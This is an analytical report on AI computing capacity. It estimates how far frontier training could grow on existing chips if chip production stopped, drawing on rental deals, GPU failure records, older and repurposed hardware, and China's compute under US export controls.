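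Experiments are the other large source of chips for training, and arguably the more tempting one, because customers wouldn't notice if they stopped. But developers use experiments to learn which methods still work at a large scale, and using the whole fleet to train an untested design may waste that computing time. A developer could finish its experiments first and then pause them for one run, but if it did this for run after run, it would have to fall back on old ideas. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier might manage with fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share of final runs fits that suggestion, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question.

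A less drastic plan would leave all inference compute and half of research compute in their current uses. A quarter of OpenAI's fleet, about 436,000 H100e, would then be available for a single training run of 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 4.5 times the compute used for Grok 4. If the supply of new chips had stopped at the end of 2025, this plan could have sustained fivefold annual growth in training compute for about five months. Stopping the supply a year later would not extend that period. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple in 2026, but even a fourfold increase would be smaller than the fivefold growth in training compute.

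A company short of compute has many options between closing its service and leaving it unchanged. CNAS lists limiting customers' use, raising prices, cutting research, training smaller models and offering a worse product. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had tightened its usage limits and begun to charge by the amount used, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). So developers are willing to ration users when they have to. But Anthropic relaxed the limits as soon as it found more chips, which suggests that it regarded rationing as a temporary measure.

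### The Colossus 1 rental

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take over all the capacity of Colossus 1, the older of its competitor SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites. The site contains 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts its capacity at 276,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and an earlier Epoch AI article puts it at about 300,000.

The transfer was fast. Anthropic expected access "within the month" (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*), and Epoch AI assumes that it was using the site by 1 June. SpaceXAI had taken just over four months to turn a former Electrolux factory into a data centre with 100,000 chips, and almost 15 months to reach 276,000 H100e. In 2026 the building, power and network were already in place, Anthropic already had software for Nvidia chips, and SpaceXAI was moving its own training to the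 newer Colossus 2. A company can evidently get a complete, working cluster in weeks if the owner agrees.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the price of the agreement at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The deal also includes part of Colossus 2 and covers about 325,000 GPUs in total, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as reported in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. That is roughly $5.30 an hour for each GPU. If the 95,000 or so GPUs at Colossus 2 are GB200s, the package provides a little over 500,000 H100e at about $3.30 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 under long-term contracts in August 2025. The package also includes processors, storage and networking, but Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. At $3.30 per H100e-hour, 100 days of OpenAI's entire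 fleet at the end of 2025 would be worth about $14 billion.

Getting a cluster back takes longer than handing it over. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, but only after the first three months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June terms with the revised ones in Anthropic's October share prospectus, where the earliest exit had moved from November 2026 to April 2027 and the monthly payment at full delivery had risen to about $3.1 billion. SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that it has to balance its customer's needs against its own, including the training of Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

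The chips also moved from training to serving users, the opposite of what sustaining training under a restriction would require. SpaceXAI had built Colossus 1 to train models, and Anthropic wanted it mainly to serve its subscribers. Chips were scarce, and Anthropic, whose revenue was growing fast, paid far above the usual price for more inference capacity when it could have used the chips for training instead. A restriction on new chips would make inference capacity scarcer still. Market demand may then pull old clusters out of training, unless a developer expects a great deal from its next model or a government pays for the training run.

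### Recommendations and cloud customers at Google and Meta

Google and Meta have a reserve of chips that OpenAI and Anthropic lack, because much of Google's and Meta's hardware does work unrelated to frontier models. Google's parent company says cloud services took about half of its machine-learning compute in 2025. Epoch AI used that figure, and some guesswork about the rest, to estimate that DeepMind used 46 per cent of Google's running chips, with an interval of 32 to 67 per cent.

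On central estimates, Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation. It used roughly 1.1 million to serve cloud customers who were not using DeepMind's models, and 700,000 for other internal work, such as advertising, search, maps and translation. Meta had about 1.7 million in operation and used some 800,000 of them to select the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Internal work at the two companies thus took up about 1.5 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI's whole fleet.

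If Google had given DeepMind every chip it was running, a 100-day training run could have reached 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, 35 times the compute used to train Grok 4. That is 2.2 times what DeepMind could have reached with its own allocation, equal to about six months of growth if training compute grows fivefold a year. Much of the gain would come from chips that Anthropic uses as a Google cloud customer. Taking those chips back would help DeepMind train Gemini but wouldn't increase the total amount of frontier training worldwide.

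Chips that run recommendation systems would add to the hardware available for AI training, if their owners were willing to redirect them. Meta has reason to keep its chips where they are, since its advertising brings in over $200 billion a year and the company credits its recommendation systems with much of its recent growth. In early 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, and it began to strongly favour frontier AI only later in the year. Meta trains its recommendation models, which are large Transformers, on thousands of GPUs at a time, so some of this hardware must already be in clusters, though much smaller ones than a frontier training run needs.

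Meta's recent history also suggests that a shortage of chips isn't always what limits a developer. It built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models in late 2024. The largest training run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 GPUs, and Meta never released the model.

### Idle chips and rental prices

Some chips are idle, and a developer could redirect them to training without taking compute from other work. The largest group of these has been sold but not yet put into use. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 69 per cent of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025 was running, and 74 per cent of Meta's, which leaves about 2.1 million H100e not running across the two companies. Epoch AI derived these shares by assuming a delay of roughly six weeks to six months between sale and use, so they are not evidence that chips stay idle for longer than that.

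Technical problems can lengthen the wait between chips' delivery and their use. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months, after the servers had arrived. Chips already in use can also go offline. Epoch AI thinks capacity at Colossus 1 fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100 equivalents for part of autumn 2025, while SpaceXAI replaced cooling equipment and waited for a substation.

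Chips already in use have spare capacity. Epoch AI counts the hardware a developer has available but doesn't estimate how heavily it is used. Denain and Wu write that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because researchers wait between runs, jobs fail and people stop to debug them. A developer that replaced many experiments with one long run would therefore get more computation from the same chips than the spending shares imply. For inference, Anthropic's special limits for peak hours imply that demand for Claude varies over the day, and a fleet large enough for the peak must have some capacity free at other times.

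Rental prices are an indirect measure of how much computing capacity the industry has to spare. A one-year rental of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, as is usual for an ageing chip. Prices began rising in 2026, with increases of about 30 per cent in the industry by May. SpaceX's next large contract also suggests rising prices. From October 2026, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwell chips equal to about 280,000 H100e, which would make the price around $4.50 per H100e-hour, well above what Anthropic agreed to in May.

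Owners with usable chips to spare would rent them out at such prices, and the extra supply would bring the prices down. SpaceX rented capacity to Anthropic, and The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* quotes SpaceX's prospectus as calling the deal a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity". Rental prices are a poorer guide to spare capacity at companies that don't rent out their chips, or to chips that are busy but used inefficiently. But they suggest that very few whole, working clusters were spare in 2026, and that a developer who needed more would have had to outbid another customer.

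### Which inference chips can pretrain a model

Most chips that serve users are of the same types as those used for training. Anthropic says it both trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Whether an inference chip can help with pretraining usually depends on where it is and which chips it connects to.

A large site built for training and later switched to inference, like Colossus 1, can go back to training without new wiring. Small sites close to users can't join a pretraining run by the usual methods. Anthropic is adding some inference capacity of this second kind in Asia and Europe, partly because customers in finance, health care and government have to keep their data in their own region.

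Differences between chips divide a fleet further. Trainium2 chips probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025, and the rest was a mixture of TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Its largest uniform cluster was Amazon's campus in Indiana, which then had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. In 100 days the campus could have performed 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, almost five times the compute used to train Grok 4. Anthropic's whole fleet could in theory have performed two and a half times as much as the campus. OpenAI's chips are mostly Nvidia's, which reduces this problem, but they are less concentrated. Its only operating Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, was still less powerful in September 2026 than the Indiana campus.

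The scattered chips are more useful for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training data, since any site that can run the model for customers can also produce attempts at problems or training data with few changes. But chips do less arithmetic in such work. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, which falls to 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. On those assumptions, a redirected chip performs somewhere between half and a seventh as many FLOP as it would in pretraining. A developer that moved its inference fleet to reinforcement learning would therefore add much less to its FLOP total than the fleet's H100e suggest, although the attempts might improve the model more than the FLOP count implies.

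An AI company could also start moving chips to training without shutting down its service. The model's attempts at training tasks can be delayed by a few hours, unlike answers to customers, so the chips that serve users at peak times could generate those attempts during the rest of the day.

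## Older chips and machines built for other work

The calculations so far have assumed that chips never break. That is harmless over a few months, but a restriction on new chips could last for years, and owners would have to keep training on hardware they could not replace.

Owners retire some chips because they have failed, and others that still work because newer chips would earn more from the same space and electricity. Estimates of chip lifetimes often count both kinds of retirement together. If production stopped, owners would lose most of their reason to replace working chips, since nobody could buy newer ones, but chips would still fail.

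### How long a design stays at the frontier

Epoch AI has measured the time from a chip design's release to the publication of the last frontier model known to have been trained on it. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, that have dropped out of frontier training lasted a median of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs lasted a median of 2.6 years.

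These figures measure how soon developers replace a chip design for frontier training. A design's frontier life ends with the last large model trained on it, whether its chips then broke, moved to inference or went up for sale. Epoch AI assumes that developers have stopped using the A100 for frontier training, yet Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. If chip production stopped, developers would have no newer design to move to, so the 3.9-year figure is weak evidence of how long they could keep training.

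In their accounts, large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over six years. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* predicts that this will fall to five as Nvidia releases new designs faster. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that the true figure is one to three years, partly because Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times faster than the H100. That speed is a good reason to buy a GB200, but H100s still work after faster chips are released.

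### Where the 9 per cent figure comes from

The most quoted rate of physical failure for GPUs is 9 per cent a year. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* attributes it to David Bader, a professor of data science, who puts the rate for ordinary processors at about 5 per cent. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov shows how to calculate the same rate from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B.

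Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of the run. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9.1 per cent a year

The result depends on which faults count. The 148 faulty GPUs alone give 6 per cent a year, and all the GPU faults in Meta's table give 11 per cent. (Meta prints 30.1 per cent beside the 148, although 148 is 35 per cent of 419. The counts add up correctly, so the percentage is probably the mistake.)

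A larger problem is that an interruption doesn't always mean a chip has died. Because the GPUs in a run work in step, even a brief fault in one stops them all, though sometimes a restart clears it. Operators also remove suspect machines as a precaution. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a record of pretraining on 504 GPUs, notes that server removals don't correspond one-to-one to hardware defects. One bad machine can also cause several interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job in which only seven servers caused 37 interruptions from numerical errors.

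That later job, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Faulty GPU computation and GPU memory caused 30 per cent of them. If each server held eight GPUs, the annual rate of these faults was about 3 per cent per GPU, a third of the Llama 3 figure. Including all faults in devices that connect to a server's main board, some of which were GPUs, raises the rate to 5 per cent. Meta attributes the improvement to its earlier work on particular kinds of fault and its aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs, so part of the Llama 3 rate probably arose because operators were still learning to run a new product.

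The clearest count of parts that failed permanently comes from much older hardware. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100 GPUs that ran for a year. Of the 58 incidents recorded, 50 needed only a reset. The other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. Less than 1 per cent of the GPUs were therefore replaced, but the researchers had stress-tested the chips beforehand and rejected the weak ones, and a single failure is too few to support a precise rate.

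### Longer records

The best long-term record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. By the end, 4,220 of them (22 per cent) had failed, either from memory errors or by losing contact with the host processor. The laboratory's own study, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), covers more than 100,000 GPU-years, including later replacements. Few of those replacements failed, so the average was roughly four failures per 100 GPUs a year.

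Individual GPUs varied widely around the average. Failures clustered at around three and a half years of age, and both kinds were typical signs of failing resistors on the circuit boards. Cold air entered each cabinet from below, and GPUs in the top cage failed sooner than those in the bottom cage. *SSH-Net* (2026) confirms this pattern in a reanalysis. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that over 95 per cent of GPUs in the coolest cage still worked after three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent still worked in the best positions in that cage, and just over 60 per cent in the worst.

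The record of Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer is encouraging about how long well-cooled chips last, but it also gives reason to worry about defects shared by many chips. Oak Ridge used more than 30,000 GPUs to fill Titan's 18,688 slots, so it relied on a steady supply of replacements, which a production stop would end. Today's stock is young and consists largely of a few recent models. If one of them has a flaw that appears in its fourth year, owners could lose a large part of their compute within months. Results from Titan may not apply to newer chips, since an H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly three times as much as one of Titan's GPUs.

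Records for recent chips are shorter. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed 855 days of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois cluster with 1,168 A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time. Many of the serious errors needed a reset or a reboot, and one made a server unavailable for 23 hours before a reboot cleared it. But the A40s and A100s were busy only 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and the H100s had barely entered service. The logs also count errors, so they can't show how many chips would have failed permanently under several years of training. It remains unclear whether newer designs are less reliable, though *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that the H100's mean time to failure is twice the A100's.

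A much more pessimistic claim is that data-centre GPUs last one to three years. Shilov, who noted that he couldn't verify the source, took it from an investor's social media post quoting an unnamed architect at Google's parent company. Goedecke thinks the quotation came from a service that pays insiders to answer analysts' questions, which would reward a confident guess. Google called the comments inaccurate, according to GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*. The claim still circulates, including in BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. Kshirsagar writes that technical analyses have "converged" on one to three years, but for physical wear he cites only the same anonymous architect.

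Company statements suggest that chips can last longer than three years. Google is still running seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, according to analysts quoted in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), and Nvidia's finance chief says the same of GPUs shipped six years ago. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, and the surviving chips don't show how many others failed. Still, such statements would be hard to make if three years were the maximum. Titan's record is stronger evidence against a three-year maximum because it doesn't depend on anyone's word about a current product.

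### How fast the stock would shrink

If a constant fraction *f* of the remaining chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*. At an annual failure rate of 9 per cent, 0.91^5, or 62 per cent, of the chips are left after five years.

| Chips lost each year | Basis | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
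| 4 per cent | Rough average for Titan | 88% | 82% | 66% |
| 9 per cent | Llama 3 faults, each counted as a dead chip | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 20 per cent | Pessimistic assumption | 51% | 33% | 11% |

These losses would hardly affect how long frontier runs could keep growing after a stop, because growth would end for lack of additional chips long before wear made much difference. If runs grow fivefold a year, losing 9 per cent of the chips brings the limit forward by three weeks, and losing 38 per cent brings it forward by three and a half months.

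Wear matters more for training at a constant size, but far more chips would remain than such training needs. On the fivefold trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 would need about 1.1 million H100e for 100 days. If the world's stock was then 53 million H100e and 9 per cent were lost each year, about 21 million would remain after ten years, enough for 19 such runs at once. If 20 per cent were lost each year, there would still be enough for five. These estimates become less reliable over time because they assume a constant rate of loss, while old chips may fail faster than young ones, and no large group of modern AI chips has yet been running for ten years.

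Ageing would disrupt very large training runs before the stock of working chips ran low. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting all of them takes up to ten minutes, which leaves only 44 per cent of the time for training. If ageing doubled the failure rate, the next failure would typically come before the restart finished, and training would almost stop. Meta's newer method restarts only the group of GPUs with the fault while the others continue. It cuts the delay to three minutes and raises useful time to 80 per cent. With twice as many failures, about two thirds of the time would be useful. Developers could therefore train on ageing chips, but they would need fault-tolerant software and would get less training from each chip.

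### Repair and spare parts

Failed chips would be scattered across machines that otherwise work. If 62 per cent of GPUs survive five years and failures are independent, only about 2 per cent of eight-GPU servers would still have all eight working (0.62^8). Owners would therefore have to take working GPUs from some servers to replace failed ones in others. Cao and colleagues showed that a small team can assemble a cluster from used modules, boards and network cards, though they had to write their own software to get good performance.

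A ban on AI chips need not cover most of the other parts that break. In the V100 cluster, seven of the eight replacements were CPUs and network cards, which factories would presumably continue to make. High-bandwidth memory is harder to replace because manufacturers package it with the processor. It caused 23 per cent of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, more than any other single cause. Recent Nvidia chips can substitute a limited number of spare memory rows for faulty ones. Once the spares for a bank of memory run out, the owner may have to replace the whole GPU.

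Manufacturers would have to keep repairing chips as well. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM has seen hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. That is far above 9 per cent a year, but it covers all kinds of hardware, and much of the failed hardware returned to service. If a production stop also halted repairs or the supply of replacement modules, more of those faults would become permanent. The effect of a stop would depend on whether its rules treated a repaired chip as new.

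Operators already keep spare machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on 60 servers with four in reserve, and hardware problems almost every week. Cao and colleagues provided 10 per cent extra GPUs, and Cui and colleagues estimate from Delta's record that large systems need 5 to 20 per cent extra. An operator with no replacements on order would also have to set aside some working chips as spares.

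Careful use can slow the losses. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) notes that machines that have failed once are more likely to fail again, even after repair. BlueLM's developers reduced their cluster's daily failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent by working on recurring faults. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) suggests giving unreliable machines short jobs that are easy to repeat, or running their components at lower speeds. Owners have little reason to accept slower chips while they can buy new ones, but they would have good reason to if they no longer could.

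### Electricity and the second-hand market

Older chips need more electricity for the same work. A V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 300 watts, and an H100 performs 989 trillion on 700 watts. The V100 therefore uses about 3.4 times as much electricity per operation, before counting the electricity it uses while waiting for memory or other chips.

In practice the difference can be much larger. Cao and colleagues compared their V100 cluster with newer GPUs on inference. Electricity per token cost about two and a half times as much as on an H100 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and about 32 times as much for one with 70 billion. Each V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory, so they had to spread the larger model over up to 80 GPUs, each passing its results to the next. They didn't test training, which needs far more memory.

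These costs explain why companies retire chips that work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that when electricity is limited, a data centre earns more by giving its power to newer chips, and that an old chip becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than anyone will pay for its output. In December 2025, when an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, Princeton CITP described prices as having fallen to operating cost plus a small margin. Electricity can account for only a little of the H100's price, since the chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1.45 kilowatts, which costs 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff, buildings and maintenance add to the cost, but an H100 was far from too expensive to run, even before rents rose in 2026.

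Resale prices have fallen steeply. A V100 that cost $10,000 new sold for about $60 in March 2026, and a 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900. By then the 128-GPU cluster would have cost about $22,000 to build, compared with $600,000 for a system of eight new B200s.

V100s are cheap, but a million of them would equal only about 63,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Colossus 1, and the processors alone would draw 300 megawatts. They are cheap only because data centres keep discarding them for newer models. After a stop, owners would keep chips they would otherwise have sold, so the supply of second-hand chips would shrink just as demand for them grew. The main effect on older hardware would be that today's H100s stayed in frontier training well beyond the usual 3.9 years.

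### Cryptocurrency mining hardware

Until September 2022, people earned the cryptocurrency Ether by running a repetitive calculation on graphics cards. Ethereum, the network behind it, then switched to a system that needs no mining, and the cards lost their main use almost overnight. Just before the change, the network performed roughly 900 trillion of these calculations a second. A popular card, Nvidia's RTX 3070, managed about 60 million, so the total was equivalent to about 15 million such cards. (Some of the work came from specialised machines, and many cards were slower, so the real number is uncertain.)

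At peak 8-bit speed, 15 million RTX 3070s match about 1.2 million H100s, but at the 16-bit precision common in training they match only about 600,000. Either amount would have been very large in 2022, but even the larger is less than 3 per cent of the estimated stock of AI computing power in late 2026. The cards are also poorly suited to pretraining. An RTX 3070 has only 8 gigabytes of memory, and miners often connected cards through the slowest type of slot because mining involves almost no communication. Former mining cards still seem to work after years, as Goedecke notes, but miners sold many of them to gamers long ago. CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum mining company, built its AI business on data-centre GPUs instead.

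Bitcoin machines are useless for training. Their chips compute a single function, SHA-256, in fixed circuits, and no software can make them multiply matrices.

Bitcoin mining sites are more useful than the mining machines. Researchers at Cambridge estimated in 2025 that Bitcoin mining used 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of almost 16 gigawatts. That is about enough for 10 million H100e at the same power per H100e as Anthropic's Indiana campus. Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner, began converting sites for CoreWeave's AI chips in 2024. However, the sites are scattered, and converting them requires better cooling, faster networks and more reliable power.

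If production of new chips stopped, there would be less competition for power, so cryptocurrency mining sites would matter less than they do now. They could still help a developer that wanted to gather existing chips in one place. Miners also look for cheap electricity, which is what an owner of old, inefficient GPUs needs most.

### Scientific supercomputers

Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that entered full service in 2021, shows that scientific machines can train language models but add little training capacity. It has 158,976 general-purpose processors, made by Fujitsu, and no GPUs. A group that included the Tokyo Institute of Technology, Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN used 13,824 of them to train Fugaku-LLM, released in May 2024. The group had to adapt software written for GPUs and speed up matrix multiplication and communication between processors.

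The model has 13 billion parameters, and the group trained it on 380 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 13 × 10^9 × 380 × 10^9 ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 17,000 times as much computation as training Fugaku-LLM. Fugaku-LLM used less than a tenth of the Fugaku supercomputer, but even the whole machine could perform only 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, about a ninetieth of Grok 4's total. That assumes 30 per cent utilisation, which is probably generous. Fugaku's peak 16-bit speed equals that of about 2,200 H100s, but it would need roughly 30 megawatts, compared with about 3 for the H100s.

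Supercomputers with GPUs are more useful for AI training, but they become outdated for it quickly. Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, or about 1,700 H100 equivalents.

Newer machines are larger. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD processors, each with nearly the 8-bit speed of an H100. Together they have 3 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If the laboratory used all of El Capitan for a 100-day training run at 30 per cent utilisation, the run would reach 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a little under half of the compute used to train Grok 4. A 220-day run could match Grok 4's total. The United States government built El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons without testing them, so most of that work would have to wait or move to another machine.

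## China's AI laboratories under export controls, 2022 to 2026

China's AI laboratories are the closest thing to a real test of how AI training fares when new chips are hard to get. The United States has limited the chips they can buy since October 2022, and in November 2026 it began to limit the chips they can rent abroad. The laboratories have trained new models throughout. How they did so matters, because continuing on old chips is different from finding new suppliers.

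### The controls in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the chip rules and decides on export licences.

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts chips that exceed certain limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia can no longer sell the A100 in China, so it designs the A800 and H800, which have slower links but roughly the same arithmetic speed.
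- 17 October 2023: BIS tightens the limits, in its own words to BIS "reinforce" the first set, and they now cover the A800 and H800. Nvidia replaces them with the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed. Chinese-owned companies in other countries also need a licence from now on.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.
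- 13 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes in detail. In May the new administration announces that it won't enforce it.
- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for the H20. The administration reverses this in July, but China then restricts H20 imports itself.
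- 13 January 2026: BIS starts to consider H200 sales to China case by case, under the policy in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).
- 31 May 2026: BIS reminds exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need a licence (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) covers the guidance).
- 19 November 2026: a rule on renting chips abroad takes effect.

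The reminder of May 2026 followed a year of confusion. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) argued that the government had folded its older restrictions into the AI Diffusion Rule and then stopped enforcing that rule without replacing it. In the meantime, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The H200 policy had less effect than seemed likely. According to Feith, China had received no H200s by April 2026, perhaps partly because Beijing wanted its laboratories to use Huawei's chips. In November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping China licensed chips from the Hopper series, which includes the H200.

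### China's compute by source

In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed public count of China's computing power. Aqib Zakaria, a ChinaTalk analyst, added up the computing power that Chinese companies obtain through every route.

| Source | H100e (central estimate) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
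| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, since Nvidia and AMD report their revenue. These purchases include about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and almost 1.5 million H20s. The H20s amount to only 224,000 H100e, but their memory bandwidth arguably makes them better than H100s for inference, so the table understates China's inference capacity.

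The estimate of rented compute is the least certain. Zakaria started with known projects in Southeast Asia, allowed for others in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and then multiplied by a factor to account for undiscovered ones. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, his colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated the total from how much compute China's models would need for training and for serving users. He also reached about 2.8 million H100e. The two compared their work only after they had finished, but Corvino admits to a good deal of guesswork, and two estimates this uncertain may agree by chance.

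Customs records provide another check. In a summary listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI finds that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, counting Chinese-made chips, has ended up in China. Without the rented capacity, Zakaria's total is about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 per cent of the 20 million that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

The A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before October 2023, together with a few AMD chips, come to about 217,000 H100e, less than 8 per cent of China's total compute. Nearly all the rest arrived after BIS had tightened the rules. If every route had closed that October, Chinese laboratories would have had only those chips and a small number of others. A single 100-day run using all 217,000 H100e at 30 per cent utilisation could have performed about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, a little over twice the compute used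 to train Grok 4. With 16-bit arithmetic, the run would have about equalled Grok 4's training compute. It would have required every such chip in the country, but the chips were spread across many places and busy with other work.

Chinese laboratories got through the controls mostly by finding other ways to get or use new chips, not by redirecting existing hardware.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from the almost 300,000 H100e that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for allegations that may be false and raises it to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The largest source of uncertainty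 is the share of the trade that investigators and journalists have found, which Epoch AI assumes is about a quarter but could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each probably handles, which gives 700,000.

Other evidence shows that the trade is large but does not settle its size. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The older estimates partly depend on one another. The Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, Zakaria based his total of 452,000 H100e on that number, and Epoch AI used much of the same method for its count of sellers.

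In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, published figures attributing 24 per cent of China's AI computing power to renting abroad and 22 per cent to smuggling, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. Epoch AI's median estimate would put the smuggled share higher, at roughly a third.

Most of the difference comes from the totals used to calculate the shares. Epoch AI counts only chips physically in China. Its figures imply about 1.2 million H100e from legal purchases and domestic production, so the 660,000 smuggled H100e make up 35 per cent of its total. Adding the million or so H100e that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad lowers the smuggled share to 23 per cent, almost exactly IFP's figure.

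The estimates also cover different periods. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the IFP study, gives China's total for 2026 as 4.6 million H100e, of which about 1 million are rented. If IFP's 22 per cent applies to that total, its estimate of smuggled hardware is about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025 alone, and another year at that pace would have taken its total to about 1.1 million. The two organisations seem to agree fairly well about quantities, and the gap between "a third" and "22 per cent" comes from how the shares were calculated.

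### Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei made over three quarters of the Chinese compute in Zakaria's table, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms made the rest. He converted these chips to H100e using the makers' specifications, and he doubts whether the chips and their software deliver that performance in practice.

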